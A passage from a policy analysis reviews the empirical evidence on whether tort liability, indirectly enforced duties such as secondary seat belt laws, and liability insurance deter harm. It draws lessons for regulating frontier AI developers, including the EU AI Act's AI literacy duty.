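Military medicine is a more extreme case, because active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue for malpractice when they are treated on a base. In a 2019 study that Courtemanche and Garuccio summarize, Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity led doctors to perform fewer diagnostic procedures. Studies of damage caps, which leave some liability in place, disagree about whether caps change testing at all. Removing liability completely does seem to change what doctors do, but fewer tests harm patients only if the omitted tests would have found something useful.

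The main evidence that capping damages harms patients comes from *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). It studies Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. Using difference-in-differences, it compares the change in avoidable hospital injuries in these states with the change over the same years in 26 states that did not adopt caps. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015), who reviewed the working paper for Jotwell, a broad range of these injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps.

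### Why the medical studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Earlier researchers mostly measured deaths, while Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries but no clear rise in deaths. They think hospitals make more mistakes after a cap, but usually not mistakes serious enough to kill. They also found that safety declined gradually, so a study that ended soon after the reform would miss most of the decline. However, they identified injuries from hospital billing records, which omit many injuries, and they accept that some other change in the five states could have caused the decline.

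Many of the other studies did not isolate the effect of the law. Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the 37 studies in the review by Mello and colleagues measured liability risk by the number of claims, the cost of claims or the price of insurance. Bad care can raise all three. If liability makes every doctor somewhat more careful but the least careful doctors still attract the most lawsuits, the data will show the highest liability alongside the worst care, which hides the deterrent effect. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem.

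Even a perfect study of malpractice reform might find little effect, because few victims of malpractice ever claim. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) reports that only 2% to 3% of negligently injured patients file a claim and that only half of those receive any money, so about 1% to 1.5% are paid. If each payment equalled the harm, doctors and their insurers would bear 1% to 1.5% of the harm that negligence causes. A cap that halved every payment would reduce this to between 0.5% and 0.75%, so the expected cost of carelessness would be close to zero with or without the cap. Insurers bear most of that cost, and Engstrom notes that a doctor's premium usually does not depend on the doctor's own record of claims.

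Doctors may not see much connection between careless work and lawsuits either. Patients have sued 31% of American physicians at some point, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio, and more than 70% of the suits end without a payment. Sage and Underhill argue that doctors learn about liability from rumours and anecdotes and often do not know their own state's law. If doctors think lawsuits are random, they have little reason to take more care to avoid them, and they cannot take less care in response to a damages cap they have never heard of.

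Liability can also make care worse. Doctors who fear lawsuits may conceal mistakes that their colleagues could have learned from, or order unnecessary procedures that carry risks. A cap on damages could then make some doctors less careful while sparing other patients needless treatment, so average outcomes might stay the same even if liability deters carelessness.

An AI developer is more like a hospital than a doctor, because it has lawyers who keep up with the law and it controls how it builds and tests its models. Mello and colleagues favour making hospitals, not individual physicians, primarily responsible for malpractice. Sage and Underhill also expect liability to work better on organizations, because many medical errors arise from how a hospital organizes its work. This is a reason to expect developers to respond more strongly to liability than doctors have. But AI could easily have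 a low rate of claims too, because harm from a model is also hard to trace.

### Motor insurance without fault

Drivers have a strong reason to take care even without liability, because careless driving can kill them. In the 1970s, several American states, Quebec and New Zealand adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim on insurance instead of suing the driver who caused the crash. Careless drivers then owe less, so deaths should rise if liability had been making people drive more carefully.

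In the reviews that van Rooij and Brownlee summarize, six studies found that no-fault insurance increased fatal accidents by 2% to 15%. Five others, including the study that covered the widest range of accidents of all eleven, found no effect.

Differences between the schemes explain some of this. Most American plans replaced only part of tort law, since badly injured people could still sue for pain and suffering. Quebec abolished lawsuits for road injuries, so its reform tests the effect of removing liability more directly. Schwartz reports that Gaudry found fatal accidents there rose by 7% and accidents with injuries by almost 32%, while Devlin put both increases at about 10%. But Quebec's insurers stopped charging teenagers higher premiums at the same time, and Gaudry blamed that change more than no-fault itself. In New Zealand, road deaths fell after the reform, but new seat belt and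 helmet laws were introduced around the same time, and an oil crisis reduced driving.

The studies are split between those that find more deaths under no-fault and those that find no effect. If no-fault made no difference anywhere, chance should have led a few researchers to find that it saved lives. Engstrom, who also reviewed this literature, considers that possibility all but ruled out. The pattern therefore suggests a small increase in deaths in at least some places, although many of the studies use data from the same American states and so are not independent.

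A small effect could still matter a great deal. In 1992, 40,300 Americans died on the roads. A 5% increase nationwide would mean about 2,000 more deaths a year, but a researcher comparing a handful of states could easily miss it.

### Safer products and withdrawn products

Manufacturers are the closest comparison to AI developers. Like a developer, a manufacturer makes design decisions that affect thousands of customers at once.

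The first large studies linked greater liability to more innovation, although business groups often argue that liability stifles it. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarizes two of these studies. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development for their size. This is only a correlation, and companies in dangerous industries may need more of both. The second study, by Galasso and Luo, found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Doctors facing lawsuits may want safer equipment, so reducing their liability would reduce demand for it.

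Medical implants are the clearest case of liability driving companies out of a market. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold small quantities of polymers to makers of replacement joints, heart valves and other implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and could afford to pay. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, where their revenue was tiny compared with the possible damages.

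Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Even with jaw and breast implants excluded, the two types involved in the lawsuits, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign polymers. DuPont's polymer research did not decline, because implants were such a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any injuries those devices would have caused.

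Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals where a large company supplies many small ones that would go bankrupt if sued, and they name AI and robotics as likely examples. A frontier developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in much the same position as DuPont. If a start-up built a medical service on the model and could not compensate the patients it injured, the patients would sue the developer. The developer might then improve the model's medical answers or forbid medical uses instead.

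*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Rivals also applied for fewer approvals in that category, with a drop about half as large. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and neither applications in other categories nor patenting declined.

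The slowdown could have causes other than companies abandoning dangerous products. A company may delay a safer design because plaintiffs can present the change as evidence that the old design was defective. It may also wait to learn what standard the court will set, or its managers may be too busy with the lawsuit.

The devices that companies did introduce during and after litigation appear to have been safer. They had fewer reports of injuries and deaths, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The companies also filed more patents on safety during the lawsuits, but not afterwards. The injury figures are weaker evidence than the patents because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, and a device with few reported injuries may have had few users.

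Two rule changes in the same study show that the effect of liability depends partly on whether a regulator publishes what manufacturers already know about dangerous products. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it kept from the public. The database received 5.8 million reports. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were published.

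The other change resembled a safe harbour. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits over the design of devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices that had gone through a lighter review. The remaining lawsuits no longer slowed new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing faults more often than design.

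Surveys from the 1980s show redesign and withdrawal side by side. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked 2,000 chief executives how their companies had responded to product liability, and about 270 replied. Schwartz gives the results:

| Company's response | After actual liability experience | In anticipation of liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved the safety of products | 35% | 19% |
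| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Improved warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

These executives reported far more changes after liability had reached them than when it was only a prospect, though in theory the prospect should be enough to change what a company does. This is a bad sign for harms that must not happen even once. The low response rate makes the percentages unreliable, and the Conference Board seems to have run the survey largely because businesses felt that an earlier one had understated how much liability harmed them. Interviews can be just as hard to interpret. In the summary of its 1983 study of nine large manufacturers, RAND called liability a powerful influence on design, but in the body of the report Schwartz found only one company whose designs had become much safer because of it.

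Withdrawing a product can help or harm the public. Schwartz describes manufacturers removing consumer products whose chemicals could explode, which was presumably good. The maker of Bendectin, an effective drug for nausea in pregnancy, won nearly all the lawsuits against it but stopped selling the drug because defending it cost too much. That probably left patients worse off. Monsanto abandoned a substitute for asbestos that might have saved lives or caused cancer. Counting cancelled products doesn't distinguish between these cases, and counting cancelled AI models would have the same problem.

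### When the law raised liability

Most of the statistical studies examine laws that reduced liability, whereas proposals to make AI developers liable would increase it. The evidence on increases is older and more limited, but more of it favours liability. In 1908 Congress made it easier for injured railway workers to sue their employers. One study cited by Schwartz estimates that the law saved as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. Schwartz also interviewed risk managers at two railways and learned that railways began protecting workers' hearing after many workers claimed for hearing loss.

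Some courts have created new duties for doctors. Canada's leading decision on informed consent required doctors to tell patients more about the risks of treatment. Two years later, only 26% of surgeons had heard of the decision. Almost 60% of those surgeons, or about 15% of all surgeons, had started spending more time discussing risks. A California decision made therapists considerably more willing to warn people their patients had threatened.

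The effect of a decision in Washington State is less certain. In 1974 the state's highest court held that eye doctors must include a glaucoma test in routine examinations, even for patients under forty. By 1977 Washington had risen from thirteenth to fifth among seventeen states in how often doctors tested these younger patients. But testing had increased in other states too, and the researcher who collected the figures attributed only a small part of Washington's increase to the ruling.

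Each of these rulings required doctors to do a specific thing. Most malpractice law is much vaguer, and a doctor can only guess what an expert witness will later call reasonable. The economic theory of vague standards predicts that specific duties will have a more reliable effect. Frakes and Jena (2016) support this prediction in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which uses hospital records to study states that changed the standard by which courts judge doctors. They found some evidence that care improved when the law began to require better care. Care did not get worse when states lowered the standard or capped damages.

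If that asymmetry is real, the many studies of damage caps are weak evidence of what new liability would do. In their 2014 working paper, Frakes and Jena warned that researchers who study only caps may be drawing limited conclusions. The asymmetry has several plausible explanations. A cap changes the size of a payment but not what doctors have to do. Doctors may also keep up good habits, and hospitals may keep equipment they have already bought, after the legal reason for them weakens. And if professional ethics or regulation already requires a certain level of care, reducing liability will not push care below that level.

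A first ruling on how much testing a frontier developer owes the public would be more like the informed consent decision than a damage cap. Its effect would depend on how specific it was and whether developers heard about it. Three-quarters of Canada's surgeons had not heard about the informed consent decision, but developers almost certainly would hear about a ruling on testing.

### Two overall verdicts

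van Rooij and Brownlee brought together the main reviews of whether tort liability deters. They found the evidence inconclusive in every field except one, the liability of company directors to shareholders, where directors with insurance took more risks. For the rest, they concluded that "we do not know". That is more pessimistic than Schwartz's moderate view that liability does deter, though less than the models predict.

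The two verdicts differ mainly in the evidence they rely on. Van Rooij and Brownlee left out surveys and laboratory experiments and summarized reviews, most of them about statistical studies. Schwartz also counted interviews, reasoning that weak evidence is better than none. The risk manager of a supermarket chain, for example, told Schwartz that executives often rejected safety proposals justified only by customer goodwill, but usually approved them when the manager could cite a recent payout they would have prevented. Interviews like this can show how liability affects a decision, which accident statistics cannot. But risk managers have an interest in believing that their work matters, and they cannot know what their employers would have done without the threat of lawsuits.

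Inconclusive evidence does not mean that liability has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study estimates that a damage cap changed injuries by 0%, with a margin of error of ±12 percentage points. The study would not show whether liability deters, because its result is compatible with both no effect and the 10% increase that Zabinski and Black found. To show that liability does not deter, a study would need a margin of error small enough to rule out any worthwhile effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that they often could not tell a true zero from an imprecise estimate. They conclude that a reform works in at least some cases when half the studies of it find an effect and half find none.

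Schwartz's moderate view fits this evidence better than the view that liability does nothing. Zabinski and Black found more injuries after damage caps, about half the no-fault studies found more deaths, and device makers changed their products during lawsuits. In medicine and driving, though, the effects are so small or uncertain that many researchers could not find them. Manufacturers seem to respond more strongly, but van Rooij and Brownlee's conclusion about product liability comes from a 1992 review that covered only two studies in that field. Their conclusion does not consider Galasso and Luo's work on medical devices.

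## Duties that count only when another rule is broken

The closest natural experiment on aggravating factors comes from American seat belt laws. Under a primary law, police can stop and fine a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, they can fine the driver for the belt only after stopping them for something else, such as speeding. Both laws impose the same duty, but under a secondary law, a driver who breaks no other traffic rule can't be fined for ignoring it.

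A secondary law differs slightly from an aggravating factor because the belt offence carries its own fine once police have made the stop. But the incentive is nearly the same. In both cases, ignoring the duty brings no penalty until the offender is caught breaking another rule, and then it increases the total penalty.

New York adopted the first American seat belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed. By January 2022, 34 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws and 15 states had secondary ones.

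### Belt use and deaths

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tracked belt use across the country from 1983 to 1997. Most of its figures came from observers at intersections who counted how many people in front seats wore belts. Belt use averaged 30% without a law. A secondary law raised it by about 11 percentage points, and a primary law by about 22.

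Half the effect is a lot for such a weak threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police have a 10% chance each year of stopping an unbelted driver for something else, and would then add a $50 fine for not wearing a belt. The expected cost is $5 a year, or about a cent and a half a day. About one person in nine started wearing a belt, though few people would change a daily habit to save that much.

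More belt use should mean fewer deaths. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis of deaths among people in vehicles, added 22 years of data and tried a newer statistical method.

| Estimate | Primary law | Secondary law | Further effect of upgrading from secondary to primary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and Einav, 1983–1997 | 5.9% fewer deaths | 4.0% fewer deaths | No clear effect |
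| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–1997 | 5.4% fewer | 3.3% fewer | No clear effect |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019 | 9.1% fewer | 3.8% fewer | No clear effect |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019, newer method | Similar fall | Close to zero | No clear effect |

Primary laws cut deaths by roughly 5% to 9% in every version of the analysis. The estimated effect of secondary laws is smaller and disappears under the newer method. The older method compares changes in each state with changes in other states, including some that already had the law. Those states make a poor comparison if a law saves more lives each year as people get used to it. The newer method compares a state only with states that never adopted that kind of law.

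Forty-two states adopted a secondary law at some point, so nearly all the states left for comparison had primary laws. A secondary law could appear to have no effect compared with a primary law, even if it worked. But Anderson and colleagues got similar results when they shortened the period to include comparison states with no belt law yet, which makes it less likely that the choice of comparison states explains the results.

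Neither study found much evidence for the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 concern that belted drivers would feel safer, drive worse and kill more pedestrians.

### Why upgrading seemed to save few lives

The last column of the table shows no clear effect on deaths when states switched from secondary to primary laws. Six states had switched by 1997 and 21 more did so by 2019. This weakens the case for direct enforcement, because deaths should have fallen further in those states if primary laws save more lives than secondary ones. However, Houston and Richardson's 2006 study, which Anderson and colleagues cite, used data from 1990 to 2002 and found large falls in deaths after such switches.

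Only eight states went straight to a primary law, and one possible explanation is that they enforced belt use more strictly than the states that switched later. When Anderson and colleagues grouped all primary laws together, deaths were about 5% lower in the first year and more than 8% lower after four years or more. This grouping mixes upgrades with laws adopted from scratch, so it does not show how much the upgrades contributed.

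The timing of a state's switch to primary enforcement probably matters more. In 2004, according to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, 84% of people wore seat belts in states with primary enforcement and 73% did in states with secondary enforcement. By 2022 the figures were 92.2% and 89.5%, so a state that switched late had much less to gain.

By a rough calculation, the gain would be hard to detect. On the higher of two estimates by Cohen and Einav, each extra percentage point of belt use nationwide saves 136 lives a year, or about 0.4% of the 35,000 vehicle occupants who died in a typical year of their study. Closing the 2004 gap of 11 points would therefore cut deaths by about 4%, which a large study might detect, but closing the 2022 gap of 2.7 points would cut them by about 1%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between states.

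### Habit and norms

People in secondary states wore belts more often in 2022 than people in primary states had in 2004. Weak enforcement may therefore be enough once most people have formed a habit, although secondary states took many years to reach that level. The increase may also not be due to the law, because publicity campaigns and the reminder chimes in newer cars encouraged belt use everywhere. Some secondary states also switched to primary laws between the two dates, so the states in each group changed.

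The gap in belt use is small, but the share of people going without a belt in 2022 was about a third higher in secondary states (10.5%) than in primary states (7.8%). Earlier research that Cohen and Einav reviewed found that cautious people are more likely to obey belt laws, so those who still don't wear belts may include the drivers most likely to crash. A norm of safety testing could have the same weakness if careful developers adopted it and reckless ones never did.

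Legal scholars say a law has an expressive effect when it changes conduct by stating what society expects, apart from any penalty. Seat belt laws are a good test of this idea, as Maggie Wittlin recognized in *Buckling Under Pressure* (2011), because primary and secondary laws impose the same duty and differ mainly in the chance of a ticket. If drivers responded only to that chance, a secondary law should achieve far less than half of what a primary law does. The 11-point rise therefore fits an expressive effect. It also resembles the result of the laboratory game, in which announcing a desirable level of risk changed many players' behavior without any penalty.

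The rise may have other explanations. Some drivers may have feared a ticket because they didn't know that police needed another reason to stop them. Others may have learned from the debate over the law that belts save lives. Enforcement doesn't fully explain the remaining 11 points that a primary law adds either, because a legislature that lets police stop people for a missing belt also signals that it takes belts more seriously.

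Rear seats give some idea of how far the habit of wearing a belt spreads where no law requires it. NHTSA describes a study in Iowa, which has a primary law for the front seats and none for the rear. People there reported wearing belts 30% to 40% less often in the back. Nationally, though, observed rear belt use in 2021 was slightly higher in states that did not require rear belts (78.8%) than in states that did (77.7%). In most earlier years it was higher in the states with the requirement.

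### Extra prison time

The most literal form of aggravation is a criminal law that adds years to the sentence for another crime. Researchers can use such laws to separate deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders locked up. Suppose a robber would have gone to prison for three years anyway, and a new law adds five. The robber is in prison for the first three years with or without the new law, so if robberies fall soon after it passes, the threat of the longer sentence must be the reason.

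Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt applied this reasoning to California's Proposition 8 in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (1999). The measure, which voters approved in June 1982, lengthened sentences for people convicted of a serious crime who had been convicted of one before. Kessler and Levitt estimated that it reduced the crimes it covered by 4% within a year and by 8% within three years.

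Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring disputed this in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California* (2006). Kessler and Levitt had used crime figures only for every other year. When Webster and her colleagues added the missing years, they found that crime had started to fall before the law passed. The law could still have caused a further fall, but because the decline began earlier, the estimate of its effect depends heavily on which other crimes and places the researcher uses for comparison. Proposition 8 is therefore weak evidence that longer sentences deter crime.

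Even if Kessler and Levitt were right, their result would have little bearing on safety duties. The aggravating fact under Proposition 8 is a past conviction, which an offender can no longer change, so the law could only discourage new crimes, not encourage precautions.

Gun laws are a closer comparison, because a robber chooses whether to bring a gun. David Abrams, in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration Using Sentencing Enhancements* (2012), studied state laws that add prison time if the offender had a gun during another serious crime. On average, gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years of a state adopting such a law. He did not find a large shift towards other types of crime, which suggests that some would-be robbers gave up the robbery rather than just leaving the gun at home.

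That result is good for a gun law but less useful for a safety duty, because it suggests that developers facing an aggravated fine may often obey the other rule and still not run the safety test.

### How far drivers and offenders resemble companies

Evidence about drivers and robbers is a weak guide to how AI developers would behave. Given the seat belt studies, a duty probably changes more behaviour if authorities can enforce it by itself. But the studies don't show how large the difference would be in a company, so they give no basis for assuming that indirect enforcement of a safety test would achieve half as much as direct enforcement.

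A safety duty that counts only when a developer breaks another rule could easily achieve less than a secondary seat belt law, which police can enforce only after stopping a driver for another offense. Fastening a belt takes a second and protects the wearer, so many drivers needed little pressure to do it. A safety test can cost millions of dollars and mostly protects other people. Drivers also break minor traffic rules all the time, and an officer who stops one can see the unfastened belt at once. A company may go years without committing another breach that an authority punishes, and even after one, the authority would have to find the missing test in the company's records. A developer's lawyers will also know exactly when a duty carries a fine, while a driver may not know whether the state's belt law is primary or secondary.

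Two differences from seat belt laws, however, make large companies more likely to comply. The increase in a large company's fine can be hundreds of millions of dollars, far more in proportion than a seat belt ticket. Large companies also employ compliance staff to follow legal duties even when a fine is unlikely, and those employees may take a duty without a penalty more seriously than its effect on profit would justify.

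Robbers often decide quickly, know little about sentencing law and risk years of their own freedom, whereas a company's managers have time and legal advice and mostly risk the shareholders' money. Data protection authorities and American sentencing judges already take a company's precautions into account when setting its fine, and those cases are a better guide to corporate behaviour than either group of individuals.

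### The EU duty to train staff in AI

Many describe the AI literacy duty in the European Union's AI Act as enforceable only indirectly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures on the "AI literacy" of their staff. This means enough skill and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand the harm it can cause. The duty extends far beyond AI developers, and the European Commission's *AI Literacy* guidance applies it even to a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements. Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho in Portugal, reads it more narrowly, as covering only AI systems that the Act regulates in some other way.

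In *EU AI Act and AI Literacy* (2025), the Irish employers' group Ibec set out the common view that the Act contains no specific fine for breaching Article 4, but that a breach will probably affect how severely authorities treat a company's other infringements.

Ibec is right that the Act itself sets no fine. Article 99 provides for three levels of maximum fine, and for a large company the limit is whichever figure is higher:

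- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI.
- €15 million or 3% for breaching a list of other duties.
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that Article 4 is on none of these lists.

Poor literacy training could plausibly count as an aggravating factor, but this is not guaranteed. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was negligent, which organizational measures the company had taken, and "any other aggravating or mitigating factor". Training is an organizational measure, so an authority could hold its absence against a company, but the article does not mention literacy. Authorities also weigh these factors when deciding whether to fine a company at all,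 so poor training could lead to a fine instead of a warning, or to a larger fine.

An aggravating factor also matters only when another rule is broken, and the EU has postponed many of the rules most likely to be broken. According to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. Until those dates, poor training can aggravate only a breach of rules already in force, such as the bans on certain uses and the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

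### National fines and private suits

Contrary to the common view, Article 4 is a directly sanctioned duty in any member state whose national law penalizes a breach of it. Article 99 also requires every member state to set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation", which includes breaches of Article 4. The European Commission accepts that national authorities could penalize such a breach under national law, and considers this more likely if poor training caused an incident.

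Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), which covers 19 European countries, found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had national AI laws in place by April 2026, with proposals in nine other EU countries. Germany followed in July with the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which provides for fines under Article 99 of the EU AI Act and lets anyone complain to the Federal Network Agency about a breach of the Act.

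Each country's law lists the breaches for which authorities can fine a company, so identical companies in neighbouring countries may face different kinds of enforcement for having untrained staff. Cabral warned against this fragmentation. Authorities can use measures other than fines, but Cabral wondered whether they would prioritise a duty that EU lawmakers had not considered important enough for a fine.

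Private suits are a weaker threat. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to sue under national law and prove that poor training caused their loss. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts will presume causation in some cases, such as when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Cabral doubts that this will help with Article 4, because a claimant would still have to connect an employee's lack of training to a defect in a product.

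### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

In July 2026 the EU weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which had required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Article 4 now requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and companies need not guarantee any individual's level. The Commission's proposal went further and, according to a Bundestag document, would have made the Commission and member states promote AI literacy instead of enforcing unspecific duties against companies.

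Lawmakers kept a duty on companies but made it what A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls an obligation of means, so an authority must judge a company by the steps it took, not by what its employees know. This weakens indirect enforcement too. A claimant could argue under the old wording that employees who badly misunderstood a system had not reached a sufficient level, but under the new wording a company that offered a relevant course has a good answer even if its employees learned little from it.

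The new version is still vague, since it sets no minimum amount of training. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations. The examples and recommendations could give companies a clearer target than either version of Article 4 does.

The weaker version of the duty took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before national authorities were due to start supervising Article 4. On that timetable, companies spent almost eighteen months under the stronger duty with no authority supervising it.

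That period would have been a good test of whether companies obey a duty that nobody enforces, but the EU's own records cannot settle the question. The Commission's AI Office publishes a collection of AI literacy practices, which the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, says contains more than 40 initiatives from companies and public bodies. The organizations volunteered these examples, so the collection does not show how many others did nothing. Some of these organizations would have trained their staff without any law, because employees who understand AI tools get more out of them.

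A survey could separate the effect of the law from these other motives if it began before authorities issued their first fines and covered both countries that fine companies for breaching Article 4 and countries that do not. The national differences that Cabral regretted would then allow the same kind of comparison as the differences between American states' seat belt laws.

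## Whether liability insurers make companies safer

An insurer pays when a company loses a lawsuit, so it has a reason to check the company's safety practices even if no public authority does. Legal scholars call this influence "regulation by insurance." But insurance also weakens the company's own incentive to be careful, so insurers reduce harm overall only if their checks prevent more harm than their cover causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls this overall reduction a "net regulatory effect" and measures it against companies that face lawsuits without insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

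### From the threat of a lawsuit to an inspection

| Step | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The company buys cover because it fears lawsuits | Victims who can sue and win, and a company that must insure or would rather not carry the risk itself |
| The insurer sets the premium by the company's own risk | Data on past losses, and a way to tell careful clients from careless ones |
| The insurer makes certain precautions a condition of cover | Evidence about which precautions work |
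| The insurer inspects the company | Technical staff, access, and clients who won't leave for a less intrusive rival |
| The insurer turns away bad risks, or rejects claims from clients that broke the conditions | Rivals that won't take the same clients on easier terms |

The invented developer can spend $10 million on a test that halves a 1% yearly chance of $4 billion in harm. Suppose 40% of claims succeed if it skipped the test and none succeed if it ran the test. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $16 million a year if the developer skips the test and nothing if it runs it. If the insurer can see whether the developer tests, it can charge $16 million less for testing, which is more than the test costs. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the insurance removes the incentive that liability created.

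A policy with a low limit changes much less. If it pays at most $300 million, the insurer expects to lose only $1.2 million a year on a careless developer. The insurer can't offer a discount anywhere near the cost of the test, and it has little reason to pay for a serious inspection. The developer still bears the other $3.7 billion, at an expected cost of $14.8 million, so it will test anyway if it has the money to cover that loss.

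Insurers can influence developers more by refusing cover than through the premium they charge. Trout notes that business customers practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance, so losing a policy could cost a developer far more than the premium.

### The optimists and their critics

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case that in some fields insurers are better than governments at collecting the information that safety standards require, and could give people better incentives. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that nobody pays government regulators for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money when it misjudges a risk. In the fields they describe, the law supplies only a simple rule, such as absolute liability or no liability, and people get their safety instructions from insurers.

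Some historical evidence supports the idea that insurers make companies safer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how fire insurers founded the association that drafts America's model fire codes and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped car design.

Fire insurers have a stronger reason to prevent harm than liability insurers do, though. A fire insurer pays when its client's own building burns, whether or not anyone sues, and the client doesn't want a fire either. A liability insurer pays only if an injured third party makes a successful claim, so it can save money by preventing the injury or by defeating the claim.

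Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the optimists in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers try to counter the carelessness that insurance encourages, but think it is greatly overstated that insurers can replace safety regulation. According to Trout, critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share, failing to coordinate with each other, and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information. Competition explains much of this. If an insurer pays for research into which precautions work, its rivals can copy the resulting requirements for free, and if it enforces them strictly, it may lose clients to an insurer that doesn't.

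### Directors' insurance and fuel tanks

Directors' and officers' insurance covers managers when shareholders sue them, and the studies of it mostly support the critics. Seven studies in the review that van Rooij and Brownlee summarize found significant moral hazard. One of them examined 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. The more insurance a company's managers had, the worse its shares did over the next three years, which suggests that managers bought extra cover when they knew the shares were overpriced. Other studies found that insured companies were more likely to overpay for acquisitions and to correct their published earnings.

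Insurers charged more when a lawsuit was more likely. But another six studies did not clearly show that higher premiums made managers more cautious. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry and concluded that insurers did not monitor their clients' conduct. The company normally pays the premium, so a higher price may not bother the manager who takes the risk.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of insurance from selection, because managers who already plan something risky have more reason to buy insurance. The shares study may show managers using what they already knew without changing their behaviour. The absence of monitoring is harder to dismiss, because inspection is supposed to offset moral hazard.

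The best evidence that liability insurers do make companies safer comes from underground fuel tanks. American law requires tank owners to show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states covered owners through public funds that charged no more for an old steel tank than for a new one. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which priced each tank according to factors such as its age and construction. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

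Fuel tanks meet nearly every condition in the table. Owners had to have insurance, there were thousands of past leaks to learn from, and an insurer could find out a tank's age and material without relying on the owner's word. Everyone also knew that replacing old tanks reduced the risk. Almost none of these conditions hold for insuring company directors, whose judgment an insurer can't measure.

However, the comparison was between private insurance and a public fund that ignored risk, and the fund was a generous kind of insurance too. The result shows that pricing by risk makes owners more careful than a flat fee does. It doesn't show whether owners with risk-priced insurance were more careful than they would have been with no insurance and the full cleanup bill to pay.

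### Whether cyber insurers improved security

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, because the technology changes quickly and insurers can't see most of the risk from outside. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their clients' exposure to attacks.

Their account covers most of the steps in the table. Insurers lacked loss data because companies did not have to report most attacks and kept quiet to protect their reputations. The data insurers did collect became outdated as attackers changed tactics. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

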